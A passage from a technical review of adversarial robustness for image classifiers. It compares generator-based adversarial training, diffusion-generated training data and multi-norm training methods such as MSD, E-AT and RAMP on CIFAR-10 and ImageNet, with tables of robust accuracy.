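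This attacker perturbs a batch of images to increase the optimal transport distance between the clean and attacked batches' features, rather than to cause misclassification directly. That distance is the least total movement needed to turn one set of features into the other. The classifier minimises its usual loss plus the same distance, so it learns to give clean and attacked images similar features, much as DIAL does.

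On CIFAR-10, with WideResNet-28-10 and a budget of 8/255, the result depended heavily on the test:

| Attack | PGD training | Random-vector attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.25% | 94.17% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 49.67% | 69.02% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.91% | 57.50% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 45.29% | 48.62% |
| CW, 20 steps | 46.99% | 41.21% |
| CW, 100 steps | 46.54% | 27.54% |

The new network's accuracy is 19 points above the PGD-trained network's under seven-step PGD, but 19 points below it under 100 steps of CW. The PGD-trained network's accuracy barely changes across these attacks. Short PGD attacks therefore missed many of the new network's errors, and 27.54% is only an upper limit on its robust accuracy.

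Even under 100-step CW, the random-vector network was more accurate than the PGD-trained one, with 38.25% against 22.87% on CIFAR-100 and 46.33% against 41.60% on SVHN. But Baytaş and Deb didn't run AutoAttack, and the CIFAR-10 results are a good reason to run it. The 38.25% on CIFAR-100 is also higher than the 33.92% that Jia and colleagues measured under CW for their best network.

The attacker may not be the main source of whatever robustness there is. When Baytaş and Deb removed the distance term from the classifier's loss but kept the attacker, CIFAR-10 accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from 57.50% to 24.55%.

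### Do these classifiers resist other norms?

A trained attacker changes how training searches the permitted set $S$, but not the set itself. Wang and Yu's attacker and the learned update rule both produce only perturbations inside the L-infinity cube, so there is no obvious reason for the resulting classifier to resist L1 attacks or warps better than a PGD-trained one. If the attacker covers less of the cube than PGD does, the classifier might even be less robust.

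These experiments can't show whether robustness transfers to a new norm. Wang and Yu, Hamm and Mehra, Jiang and colleagues, Xiong and Hsieh, and Jia and colleagues all tested their classifiers under L-infinity attacks. Baytaş and Deb describe their CW attack as an L2 attack, but they give a maximum perturbation of 8/255 for all their experiments. Whether they measured that limit in L2 or L-infinity, the attack stays inside the L-infinity cube used in training, so the low CW accuracy is evidence of weakness within the training budget.

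There is slightly more evidence about unseen budgets. On CIFAR-100, Jiang and colleagues varied the L-infinity budget of a ten-step PGD attack, and their two-step network stayed more accurate than the PGD-trained one. Baytaş and Deb found a similar lead with 20-step PGD at budgets up to 20/255. However, the first comparison used the weak baseline, and the second used an attack that had already overstated the network's accuracy at 8/255. For LAS-AT, 12/255 wouldn't be an unseen budget, because its training budgets go up to 15/255.

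Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2021) do train a network with several norms in mind, in *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness*. Their generator is closer to an assistant than an attacker. It adds noise to training images, and it learns to choose noise that will *lower* the classifier's loss under attack. One round of training works like this:

1. Pick one attack at random from a list covering several Lp norms, and use it to make adversarial examples $x^{\text{adv}}$ for the batch.
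2. Feed the clean images and some random numbers to the generator, and add its output to the images. Project the results into the budget of the chosen attack to get $x^{\text{aug}}$.
3. Take a trial training step on the noisy images, which gives temporary classifier weights $\hat\theta = \theta - \alpha\nabla_\theta L(\theta; x^{\text{aug}})$.
4. Measure the temporary classifier's loss on the adversarial examples, and change the generator's weights to reduce it: $\phi \leftarrow \phi - \alpha\nabla_\phi L(\hat\theta; x^{\text{adv}})$.
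5. Discard the temporary weights, generate new noise and update the real classifier.

Steps 3 and 4 are an example of meta-learning, in which one network learns from its effect on another's learning. The generator is rewarded for noise only if training on that noise makes the classifier more robust to the attack. LAS-AT's second score works similarly but rates attack settings instead of noise.

In the last step, the classifier minimises its loss on the adversarial examples plus a consistency term:

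$$L\big(\theta; x^{\text{adv}}\big) + \beta\cdot\frac{1}{3}\Big[\mathrm{KL}(p^{\text{clean}}\|M) + \mathrm{KL}(p^{\text{adv}}\|M) + \mathrm{KL}(p^{\text{aug}}\|M)\Big].$$

Here each $p$ is the list of class probabilities that the classifier assigns to one version of the image, $M$ is the average of the three lists, and KL measures how far one list is from another. The term is zero when the three lists are identical.

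Picking one attack at random for each batch mainly saves time. Madaan and colleagues estimate that training on several perturbation types at once takes about four times as long as ordinary adversarial training, and random choice removes most of the extra time. They also expect the switching to stop the classifier from specialising in any one attack. Hamm and Mehra's classifier had a related problem, as it lost its robustness to the first attack while training on the second, although switching after every batch leaves far less time for this to happen.

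Training covered the norms on the list, so good accuracy under them doesn't show that robustness extends to unseen attacks. The L1 results are also in dispute. A network that Croce and Hein trained only on L1 perturbations, using their stronger L1 attack, did better under L1 attacks than the network of Madaan and colleagues. Madaan and colleagues call the comparison unfair because their network must also resist other norms and loses some L1 accuracy as a result. This is a reasonable objection to ranking the two networks, but it doesn't address whether the L1 attack Madaan and colleagues used in training was strong enough. Attack strength matters because Croce and Hein found that training with a weak L1 attack can produce a network that resists that attack and little else.

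## Do adversarial examples from an image generator protect against unseen attacks?

Adversarial examples from an image generator seem to help against unseen attacks, but the main evidence is one experiment with attacks of unknown strength. A classifier trained on images altered through a generator kept 29% to 52% accuracy under four attacks it hadn't trained on, including warps and recolouring. Its lead over the best alternative is smaller than it first appears and may largely reflect higher accuracy on unaltered images. Researchers have more thoroughly tested a simpler method, adding ordinary generated images to adversarial training. This greatly improves accuracy under the norm used in training and helps somewhat under another norm, but the resulting classifiers still misclassify almost every warped image.

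### Searching a generator's inputs

A norm budget allows any small change to the pixels, and most of these changes look like faint noise. None could turn a bed around or replace a wooden floor with carpet. An image generator can make such changes because it has learned from photographs how whole scenes vary. Adversarial training can use a generator by searching its images for ones that a classifier gets wrong and training the classifier on them.

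*VENOM* (2025) defines an unrestricted adversarial example as an image that looks natural to people but that the classifier labels differently from them, with no limit on the size of the change. A generator can produce only some of these images. It also misses most of the norm ball, because a generator trained on photographs rarely produces PGD-like noise. Training on its images therefore covers a different set of changes from PGD training and doesn't automatically make the classifier robust to PGD.

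Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*, used StyleGAN, which builds an image layer by layer from two kinds of input. The style variables $y$ control broad features. In bedroom images, the coarsest layers set the camera's viewpoint, the middle ones the furniture, and the finest ones colours and materials. The noise variables $\eta$ control small details. With $g(y,\eta)$ for the finished image and $F$ for the classifier, the search runs as follows:

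1. Generate an image from random inputs, and find the class $c$ that the classifier considers least likely.
2. Change the style variables to make that class more likely: $y \leftarrow y - 0.004\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_y L(F(g(y,\eta)), c)\big)$. The noise variables follow the same rule, with steps of 0.2.
3. Repeat until the classifier gets the image wrong, and discard the image if this takes more than ten steps.

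The classifier trains on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images. To vary the examples, Poursaeed and colleagues alter only a few neighbouring layers of the generator at a time, so some images change in layout and others only in texture.

The classifier's gradients pass back through StyleGAN to its inputs, but StyleGAN's weights stay fixed. This makes the method closer to PGD than to Wang and Yu's attacker network, whose weights are trained to make the classifier err. An attacker trained only to cause errors would soon produce nonsense without a perturbation budget. Here the fixed generator keeps the images realistic, but it can produce only the kinds of variation it learned from its training images.

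The ten-step limit also keeps any style variable from moving by more than 0.04 and any noise variable by more than 2. Poursaeed and colleagues paid people to label 4,800 altered images, and the majority of three raters agreed with the intended label for 99.2% of them, so few of the training labels are likely to be wrong. The raters took 70.8% of the style-altered images for real photographs, compared with 74.7% of unaltered StyleGAN images.

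### The LSUN results

The main experiment used ten kinds of scene from LSUN, a large collection of photographs. Poursaeed and colleagues compared their classifier with others that had each trained on a different attack. The perceptual attack limits changes by a learned measure of visual similarity:

| Trained on | Clean | PGD | Warps | Recolouring | Perceptual | StyleGAN search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
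| StyleGAN search | 89.5% | 39.4% | 47.8% | 52.3% | 28.9% | 78.4% |
| PGD | 81.2% | 56.7% | 5.1% | 37.9% | 2.8% | 6.3% |
| Warps | 76.3% | 3.1% | 66.0% | 4.1% | 2.2% | 5.4% |
| Recolouring | 88.6% | 7.3% | 0.4% | 60.7% | 1.7% | 4.7% |
| Perceptual | 72.4% | 40.1% | 46.3% | 42.5% | 30.1% | 18.3% |

Training on PGD, warps or recolouring alone gives little protection against other attacks, except that training on PGD helps somewhat against recolouring. The StyleGAN-trained classifier does much better. Under each of the four other attacks, its accuracy is between 69% and 96% of that of the classifier trained on that attack.

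Perceptual adversarial training is the only close competitor. Poursaeed and colleagues report mean accuracies under unseen attacks of 42.1% for their own method and 36.5% for perceptual training (the figures in the table average 36.8%). But only the first mean includes the perceptual attack, and only the second includes the StyleGAN search, under which the perceptual classifier scored just 18.3%. Over PGD, warps and recolouring, which neither classifier had trained on, the means are 46.5% and 43.0%, so the lead shrinks from 5.6 points to 3.5.

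Nearly all of the remaining lead comes from recolouring, where the StyleGAN-trained classifier is 9.8 points ahead, compared with 1.5 points ahead under warps and 0.7 points behind under PGD. Since StyleGAN's finest layers control colour, recolouring wasn't entirely new to this classifier.

The two classifiers also differ by 17 points in clean accuracy. Over the three shared attacks, the StyleGAN-trained classifier keeps 52% of its clean accuracy and the perceptual one keeps 59%. This comparison may slightly understate the robustness of the more accurate classifier, as with DIAL-CE. The StyleGAN method's clearest advantage is that it gives similar robustness without the usual loss of clean accuracy.

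Clean accuracy rose from 88.9% with ordinary training to 89.5%, and by similar amounts on a set of celebrity faces and on CIFAR-10. When Poursaeed and colleagues tested an earlier method, which searched a different GAN for misclassified images, it lowered clean accuracy by 1.1 to 1.4 points on three datasets. They credit their own gain to the realism of their examples. But StyleGAN also supplies new images, and they don't report results for a classifier trained on the same number of unaltered generated images, so the gain may not come from the search.

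### Were the attacks strong enough?

Poursaeed and colleagues give no budgets or step counts for the four other attacks, which makes the LSUN results hard to interpret. But each attack in the table reduced at least one of the other classifiers to 4.1% accuracy or less, so none was too weak to do damage.

An attack that breaks one network can miss errors on another, as plain PGD did on DINOv2, which had no adversarial training. PGD may also have missed errors on the StyleGAN-trained classifier, which kept 39.4% accuracy under PGD without training on norm-bounded noise. Poursaeed and colleagues report no results for AutoAttack or any gradient-free attack, so 39.4% is only an upper limit on the classifier's robust accuracy.

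The 78.4% figure under the StyleGAN search depends on when the search stops. Without a step limit, the attacker could eventually move to a completely different image. Poursaeed and colleagues acknowledge that their attack would be stronger if it continued after the first error.

Their attack confirms that norm-based defences don't protect against these changes. They tested it on a classifier with randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to the input and guarantees robustness to small L2 perturbations. Its accuracy fell from 63.1% to 37.8% on noise-altered images and to 21.7% on style-altered ones. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which applies only within its L2 limit.

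### Rob-GAN

Rob-GAN uses a generator for a different purpose. Liu and Hsieh (2018), in *Rob-GAN*, started from the observation that adversarially trained networks are much more robust on their training images than on new ones. They hoped that a generator could fill the gaps between the training images. The system has three parts:

- A generator turns random numbers and a class label into an image.
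- A PGD attack perturbs the real images before the discriminator receives them.
- The discriminator has two output branches, one to tell real images from generated ones and the other to name the class.

All three work together during training. The generator learns to make images that pass as real and that the class branch labels correctly, so only the PGD perturbations are designed to cause classification errors. Afterwards, Liu and Hsieh keep the class branch and fine-tune it on real and generated images, with PGD perturbations on both.

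On CIFAR-10, this raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under a strong PGD attack from 29.6% to 36.4%. Results on 143 ImageNet classes, at a reduced resolution, allow a closer look:

| L-infinity budget | Adversarial training | Rob-GAN |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 20.05% | 32.4% |
| 0.01 | 18.3% | 25.2% |
| 0.02 | 12.52% | 19.1% |
| 0.03 | 8.32% | 13.7% |

Liu and Hsieh scaled pixel values to between −1 and 1, so the largest budget here is about 3.8/255 on the usual scale. At that budget, both classifiers keep about 42% of their clean accuracy. Rob-GAN's lead on ImageNet therefore comes from its higher accuracy on clean images.

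Liu and Hsieh tested robustness only with L-infinity PGD, the type of attack they had used in training. They expected other gradient-based attacks to give the same results but didn't report any. The generator adds new images but leaves the permitted perturbations unchanged, so there is no particular reason to expect robustness to warps or recolouring.

### The adversary critic

A classifier's mistakes might be more acceptable if people would make them too. For example, a handwritten 1 with a stroke added at the top looks like a 7. *Improved Network Robustness with Adversary Critic* (Matyasko and Chau, 2018) trains a classifier with the goal that any image that fools it into answering "7" should look like a natural 7.

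The critic is a second network with one output per class. For example, the output for 7 learns to distinguish real 7s from other digits that an attack has altered until the classifier labels them 7. The classifier minimises its ordinary loss plus a penalty that is high when the critic can spot the altered images. To lower this penalty, the classifier must learn to resist small, meaningless perturbations, so that an attack has to alter the digit itself. A second penalty is high when attacking the altered image back towards its original class doesn't restore roughly the original image.

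The attack here is a fixed procedure with no weights of its own. It repeatedly takes the shortest L2 step that would raise the target class's probability to a chosen level, according to a linear approximation. Training differentiates through the whole attack, so the gradient includes the effect of the classifier's weights on the adversarial examples. This requires second derivatives, which take a lot of compute.

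Matyasko and Chau tested the method only on MNIST. They measured the average L2 length of the perturbation needed to fool the classifier, divided by the length of the image, so higher is better. The last column gives the share of attacked images that people labelled as the attack's target class:

| Training of a small convolutional network | Clean error | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner | Their own attack | People see the target class |
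|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.64% | 0.157 | 0.148 | 0.207 | 2.5% |
| One-step adversarial training | 0.55% | 0.215 | 0.191 | 0.286 | 19.1% |
| Margin maximisation | 0.54% | 0.248 | 0.225 | 0.470 | 81.8% |
| Adversary critic | 0.93% | 0.288 | 0.278 | 0.590 | 92.3% |

The critic gave the best result under all three attacks but also raised the clean error. But much of the change in what people see doesn't require a critic. Margin maximisation, an earlier method that pushes class boundaries away from the training images, already reached 81.8%.

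DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack weren't used in training, but both measure perturbations in L2, as the training attack does, so they test new search methods within the same norm. The adversarial training baseline used the one-step L-infinity attack, which put it at a disadvantage in the L2 tests. A PGD-trained baseline would have been a more demanding comparison. Matyasko and Chau also cut the Carlini-Wagner attack from 10,000 steps to 1,000, and a longer search might find smaller perturbations. In principle, a classifier would resist unseen attacks too if every image it misclassified looked like a real member of the wrong class, but L2 tests on digits can't show whether the critic achieves this.

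### Adding ordinary generated images

The most successful use of generators doesn't search for difficult images at all. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, drew random images from a generator and added them to the training set:

1. Train a generator and an ordinary classifier on the original training images.
2. Generate a million or more new images and let the ordinary classifier label them.
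3. Train a robust classifier on a mixture of real and generated images, with PGD perturbations on both.

The objective is

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L\big(f(x+\delta), y\big)\Big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L\big(f(x+\delta), \hat y\big)\Big],$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight on real images and $\hat y$ is the ordinary classifier's label. Both terms use the same set $S$ of permitted perturbations. The generator provides more starting images, while PGD still provides all the attacks.

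The choice of generator makes a large difference. Gowal and colleagues tried several on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-28-10 and an L-infinity budget of 8/255. They tested with AutoAttack's two versions of PGD and a further attack:

| Source of extra images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 54.44% |
| Blurry random images with each class's average statistics | 55.37% |
| VDVAE, an autoencoder | 55.51% |
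| BigGAN | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 58.17% |
| DDPM, a diffusion model | 60.73% |

DDPM is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image appears. StyleGAN2's images scored slightly better than DDPM's on a standard measure of image quality but helped less. Gowal and colleagues suggest that the extra images need to be varied and to differ from the training set. They checked whether each generated image's nearest neighbour was a training image, a test image or another generated image. Ideally, each type would be the nearest neighbour a third of the time. DDPM came closest to this split, while 70% of BigGAN's images were nearest to other BigGAN images, a sign of low variety or poor realism.

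*Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) also found that diffusion images worked better than GAN images. With WideResNet-34-10, DDPM images raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 53.1% to 60.6%, while StyleGAN images lowered it to 52.5%. Gowal and colleagues did see a gain with StyleGAN2 images, perhaps because they chose the best mixture of real and generated images for each generator.

With 100 million generated images and the larger WideResNet-70-16, Gowal and colleagues reached 66.10% accuracy under L-infinity attacks. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) replaced DDPM with a newer diffusion model, EDM, and reached 70.69% with 50 million images. A separate network in that paper, trained on L2 perturbations, reached 84.86% at an L2 budget of 0.5. These are large gains under a strong test, but both studies tested each network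 only against the norm it was trained on.

### Do generated images help under other attacks?

*Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023) includes tests of networks of this kind under unseen attacks. All four below are WideResNet-70-16 networks. The test used 512 CIFAR-10 images, AutoAttack for the two norms at the usual budgets, and 100 steps of StAdv for warps:

| Extra images | Trained on | Clean | L-infinity | L2 | Warps |
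|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | L-infinity | 88.87% | 63.28% | 64.65% | 4.88% |
| EDM | L-infinity | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% | 2.93% |
| DDPM | L2 | 93.16% | 49.41% | 81.05% | 5.27% |
| EDM | L2 | 95.90% | 53.32% | 84.77% | 5.08% |

For the L-infinity-trained networks, switching to the better generator raised accuracy by 7.6 points under L-infinity attacks and 5.1 under L2 attacks, but it also raised clean accuracy by 4.5 points. Every network failed on warped images, whereas a perceptually trained AlexNet, a far older and smaller design, classified 39.65% of them correctly. More realistic training images evidently don't compensate for leaving a type of perturbation out of training.

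Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, provide a larger set of L2 results. They ran AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 networks trained at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, with extra images from EDM. ViT-B/2 is a vision transformer:

| Network | Generated images | Clean | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | None | 84.62% | 55.27% | 62.28% |
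| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 91.12% | 63.35% | 66.70% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 92.44% | 67.31% | 70.25% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% | 69.78% |
| ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 94.35% | 71.31% | 72.00% |

From the first row to the last, accuracy rises by 16.0 points under the training norm but by only 9.7 under L2, the same as the rise in clean accuracy. The architecture also changes, so the generated images may not account for the whole gain. Increasing the number of images from 20 to 50 million and using a much larger WideResNet raised L-infinity accuracy by 3.4 points but slightly lowered L2 accuracy. Under L2, the WideResNet-70-16 is also 15 points less accurate than the network that Wang and colleagues trained directly on L2 perturbations with the same architecture and number of generated images.

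On ImageNet, training on generated images could reduce transfer to unseen attacks. Huang and colleagues added four million generated images to a vision transformer's training data. Its accuracy under L-infinity attacks at 4/255 rose from 51.62% to 54.88%, but its accuracy under L2 attacks with a budget of 2 fell from 53.26% to 50.75%. The accuracy of ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, rose under both norms.

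### Using the diffusion model's features

Huang and colleagues also use the diffusion model as a teacher. While removing noise from an image, a diffusion model computes internal features that describe its content. They attach an auxiliary head to the classifier and train it to predict these features. The full loss is

$$L_{\text{AT}} - \lambda\,\mathrm{sim}\big(p(h(x')),\, d(x_t)\big),$$

where $L_{\text{AT}}$ is the adversarial training loss, $h(x')$ is the classifier's features for the attacked image, $p$ is the extra head, $d(x_t)$ is the frozen diffusion model's features for a slightly noisy copy of the original image, and sim measures how closely the two sets of features agree. Only training uses the head and the diffusion model.

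Without generated images, the extra head raised L2 accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.8 points, but clean accuracy rose by 4.6. The ImageNet results are better evidence of transfer. These networks all trained with generated images:

| ImageNet network | Clean | L-infinity, 4/255 | L2, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 74.40% | 54.34% | 43.54% |
| ConvNeXt-B, extra head | 76.30% | 56.42% | 47.64% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.67% | 54.88% | 50.75% |
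| ViT-B/16, extra head | 76.86% | 55.53% | 55.81% |

Both networks gain more than twice as much accuracy under the unseen L2 attack as on clean images. The share of clean accuracy retained under attack rises from 59% to 62% for ConvNeXt-B and from 68% to 73% for the transformer. This is better evidence for an auxiliary head than DIAL's results under unseen norms, because the attacks were stronger and accuracy under attack improved more than clean accuracy. However, it covers only one unseen norm and no warps or recolouring.

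The benefit seems to depend on how the teacher was trained. When Huang and colleagues replaced the diffusion model with a similar network trained to classify noisy images, accuracy against L-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10 fell from 64.09% to 62.62%, below the 63.35% reached without any teacher.

*Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) found that frozen diffusion features provide some robustness without adversarial training, but less than the best adversarially trained networks have. Huang and colleagues found the same at small budgets. When they re-tested a classifier built on frozen features, using an attack that averages over the defence's random noise, its robust accuracy dropped substantially.

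A diffusion model can also classify images itself. It adds noise to an image, tries to remove the noise once for each possible class, and picks the class that gives the smallest error. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* tests a version that first adjusts the image to look more natural. This version scored 75.67% under L-infinity attacks, 82.03% under L2 attacks and 89.45% under StAdv, which warps the image. The StAdv figure is hard to trust because the simpler version, without the adjustment, scored 93.55% both on clean images and under StAdv. The warps apparently did it no damage, although L-infinity attacks cut its accuracy to 35.94%. A failed attack would explain this as well as real robustness would, and a warping attack designed for the diffusion classifier could help distinguish the two.

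### Adversarial examples from diffusion models

Diffusion models have also become a common way to make unrestricted adversarial examples. According to *VENOM*, earlier GAN-based attacks produced low-quality images and often failed to fool the classifier, especially on large datasets such as ImageNet. Newer attacks alter the text description that guides a diffusion model, search its internal variables, or add PGD steps as the image forms.

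*Deceptive Diffusion* (2024) describes two ways to generate adversarial images with a diffusion model. AdvDiffuser adds an adversarial perturbation at each denoising step of an existing model, which requires an extra gradient computation every time. The other method trains a new model on images that an attacker has already perturbed, and this model then generates adversarial images by ordinary denoising. The share of its images that fool a classifier grows in proportion to the share of perturbed images in its training data. The second method needs less computation to produce adversarial images in bulk, but someone who tampers with a generator's training data could also make the generator produce such images. Anyone who used them for adversarial training would then be relying on a compromised source.

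*Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (2026) uses generated, clearly visible changes to image content to find where recognition models fail. Such tests could reveal weaknesses that norm-bounded attacks and small warps miss. Poursaeed and colleagues' training experiment would be worth repeating with a diffusion model instead of StyleGAN, stated budgets for every test attack, and a comparison group trained on the same number of unaltered generated images.

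## How do methods built for several or unseen attacks compare?

Training on several norms at once gives the clearest measured gain in robustness beyond a single kind of attack. On CIFAR-10, it raises union accuracy over L-infinity, L2 and L1 attacks from about 22% for the best single-norm network to between 40% and 45%, depending on the method. Networks trained this way also resist some attacks they weren't trained on, but they still misclassify about five images in six under a set of eight such attacks. None of the main comparisons includes an extra head or a trained attacker network.

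Many published defences still train on one norm, which leaves them much less accurate under attacks in other norms. *Auto-ART* (2026) re-tested ten networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for adversarial robustness. Their accuracy under the worst of several norms was on average 23.5 points lower than their L-infinity accuracy. The L-infinity-trained networks were consistently weakest against L1 attacks.

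### How to train on several norms

Tramèr and Boneh proposed two direct extensions of adversarial training. Both run a separate attack for each norm $p$, with its own permitted set $S_p$. The "average" strategy trains on all the resulting examples, while the "max" strategy trains only on the most harmful one for each image:

$$\min_\theta \mathbb{E}\sum_{p}\max_{\delta\in S_p}L(\theta,x+\delta,y) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \min_\theta \mathbb{E}\max_{p}\max_{\delta\in S_p}L(\theta,x+\delta,y).$$

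Suppose that the L-infinity, L2 and L1 attacks on an image produce losses of 2.0, 0.3 and 0.4. The average strategy trains on all three examples, although the network already handles two of them well. The max strategy trains only on the L-infinity example, which has the highest loss, so its training is directly targeted at union accuracy. With L-infinity and L1 attacks on CIFAR-10, union accuracy was 1.7 points lower with average than with max. On MNIST, training on all three norms gave a union accuracy of only about 50%, partly because the networks again learned thresholds that masked their gradients.

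Separate attacks also ignore the fact that an attacker can combine information from several norms during one search. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, therefore built multi steepest descent (MSD), which keeps the most harmful of three candidates at every step:

$$\delta_p^{t+1}=\Pi_{S_p}\big(\delta^t+v_p(\delta^t)\big),\qquad \delta^{t+1}=\arg\max_{\delta_p^{t+1}}L(\theta,x+\delta_p^{t+1},y).$$

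$v_p$ is the most harmful small step under norm $p$, and $\Pi_{S_p}$ returns the result to that norm's permitted set. The candidates share one gradient, so MSD takes about twice as long as ordinary adversarial training, while average and max take about three times as long.

Extreme-norm adversarial training (E-AT), from Croce and Hein, leaves out L2 altogether. It relies on their convex-hull result and trains only on L1 and L-infinity perturbations. Each batch uses only one of the two attacks, so training costs about as much as for one norm. When fine-tuning an existing network, E-AT chooses norm $p$ with probability

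$$\frac{e_p}{e_1+e_\infty},$$

where $e_p$ is the network's recent error rate under that attack. If the error is 90% under L1 and 50% under L-infinity, about 64% of the batches use L1.

Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, started from a problem with such fine-tuning. A single epoch of training on L1 examples removed much of an L-infinity-trained network's original robustness. Their method makes an L-infinity and an L1 example from every image, then minimises

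$$L_{\max}+\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i\in\gamma}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\infty(x_i)\,\|\,p_1(x_i)\big).$$

The first term is the max loss over the two attacks. In the second, $p_\infty$ and $p_1$ are the class probabilities for the L-infinity and L1 versions of an image, and $\gamma$ contains the $n$ images that the network classifies correctly under the L-infinity attack. The penalty pulls the network's L1 predictions for these images towards its correct L-infinity predictions.

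RAMP also tries to recover some of the clean accuracy that adversarial training loses. In each epoch, it trains one copy of the network on clean images and another on attacked images, then compares the two weight updates layer by layer. In layers where the updates point in broadly similar directions, RAMP mixes part of the clean update into the adversarial one. It discards the clean update in the other layers.

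### Results at the same budgets

Croce and Hein trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 from scratch with most of these methods. The budgets were 8/255 for L-infinity, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1. "Random norm" picks one of the three norms for each batch, as in the simpler method that Madaan and colleagues used as a baseline for their noise generator. The RAMP rows come from Jiang and Singh, who used the same budgets and architecture:

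| Training | Clean | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 84.0% | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| L2 only | 88.9% | 27.3% | 68.7% | 25.3% | 20.9% |
| L1 only | 85.9% | 22.1% | 64.9% | 59.5% | 22.1% |
| Random norm | 83.9% | 40.7% | 68.0% | 54.0% | 40.4% |
| Average | 84.6% | 40.8% | 68.4% | 52.1% | 40.1% |
| Max | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.5% | 43.9% |
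| E-AT | 81.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% |
| RAMP, $\lambda=2$ | 82.1% | 45.5% | 66.6% | 48.4% | 44.0% |
| RAMP, $\lambda=5$ | 81.2% | 46.0% | 65.8% | 48.3% | 44.6% |

RAMP has the top score, but its 0.6-point lead over max is not a clear one, because union accuracy varied by about that much between repeated runs of either method. With $\lambda=2$, the setting Jiang and Singh chose for their main experiments from scratch, RAMP and max tie at 44.0% union accuracy, though RAMP's clean accuracy is 1.7 points higher. Jiang and Singh also copied the other methods' results from Croce and Hein instead of rerunning them, so small differences in training could affect the comparison.

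MSD's original lead over max has disappeared. Maini and colleagues measured union accuracies of 47.0% for MSD, 40.6% for average and 34.9% for max at almost the same budgets. Stronger attacks could explain why MSD scored lower in the later test, but not why max rose by nine points. Croce and Hein probably trained max better because they had a stronger L1 attack to train with. Maini and colleagues had found max hard to tune. On MNIST, only 10% of the settings they tried for max gave a union accuracy above 40%, while about 40% of the MSD settings gave more than 50%.

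Multi-norm networks have little room to improve at these budgets without better L-infinity training. Each one does worst under L-infinity attacks, and its union accuracy is within two points of its L-infinity accuracy. The L-infinity specialist reaches only 48.1%. A multi-norm ResNet-18 that matched this figure and lost nothing to the other two norms would gain about four points over max.

The methods differ much more in training time than in accuracy. In another experiment, Croce and Hein fine-tuned an L-infinity-trained ResNet-18 for three epochs, which raised its union accuracy from 7.7% to between 40.6% and 42.6%, depending on the method. E-AT and max both reached 42.2%, but E-AT took 160 seconds per epoch and max took 466. MSD reached 42.6% and took 306 seconds per epoch.

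RAMP's results are better on larger networks, where Jiang and Singh fine-tuned existing L-infinity-trained classifiers. The ImageNet budgets were 4/255, 2 and 255:

| Network | Clean, E-AT | Clean, RAMP | Union, E-AT | Union, RAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 85.3% | 84.3% | 41.6% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 (Carmon) | 89.3% | 89.2% | 47.9% | 52.7% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 89.6% | 90.6% | 51.6% | 53.3% |
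| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 58.2% | 55.6% | 17.8% | 20.9% |
| ImageNet, XCiT-S transformer | 68.4% | 66.0% | 23.4% | 29.1% |

RAMP leads in every row, although its clean accuracy on ImageNet is about 2.5 points lower. The comparison doesn't include plain max training, which might account for part of the lead, since the RAMP loss contains a max term.

Newer papers are hard to add to these tables because they use different budgets or define union accuracy differently. *S2O* (2026) combines RAMP with a penalty based on the statistics of the network's weights and reports the best union accuracy so far at two other sets of budgets. *Generalist++* (2025) compares its method with average, MSD, E-AT and RAMP, but defines "union" as the average of L-infinity and L2 accuracy. By that definition, the L2-trained ResNet-18 above would score 48.0%, but its union accuracy over the three norms is 20.9%.

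### When the budgets change

Croce and Hein recommend E-AT's shortcut, leaving L2 out of training, only when the L2 radius from the convex-hull result is larger than the L2 budget. The usual budgets meet this condition.

Jiang and Singh kept the L-infinity and L1 budgets but raised the L2 budget to 1.5, so the geometry no longer compensated for E-AT's leaving L2 attacks out of training. Trained from scratch, E-AT reached an L2 accuracy of only 25.5%, compared with 35.7% for max and 37.2% for RAMP. Its union accuracy was also 25.5%, so L2 attacks had become its weakest point. E-AT wasn't meant for these budgets, so this isn't a fair ranking of the methods, but it does show how much robustness was missing without L2 training.

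With the L-infinity budget lowered to 2/255 and the others at their usual values, L1 was the hardest norm for RAMP, E-AT and the max method. RAMP had a union accuracy of 59.1%, compared with 56.4% for the max method and 55.4% for E-AT. When Jiang and Singh instead fine-tuned existing networks at these budgets, RAMP and the max method were almost level, at 60.1% and 60.0%.

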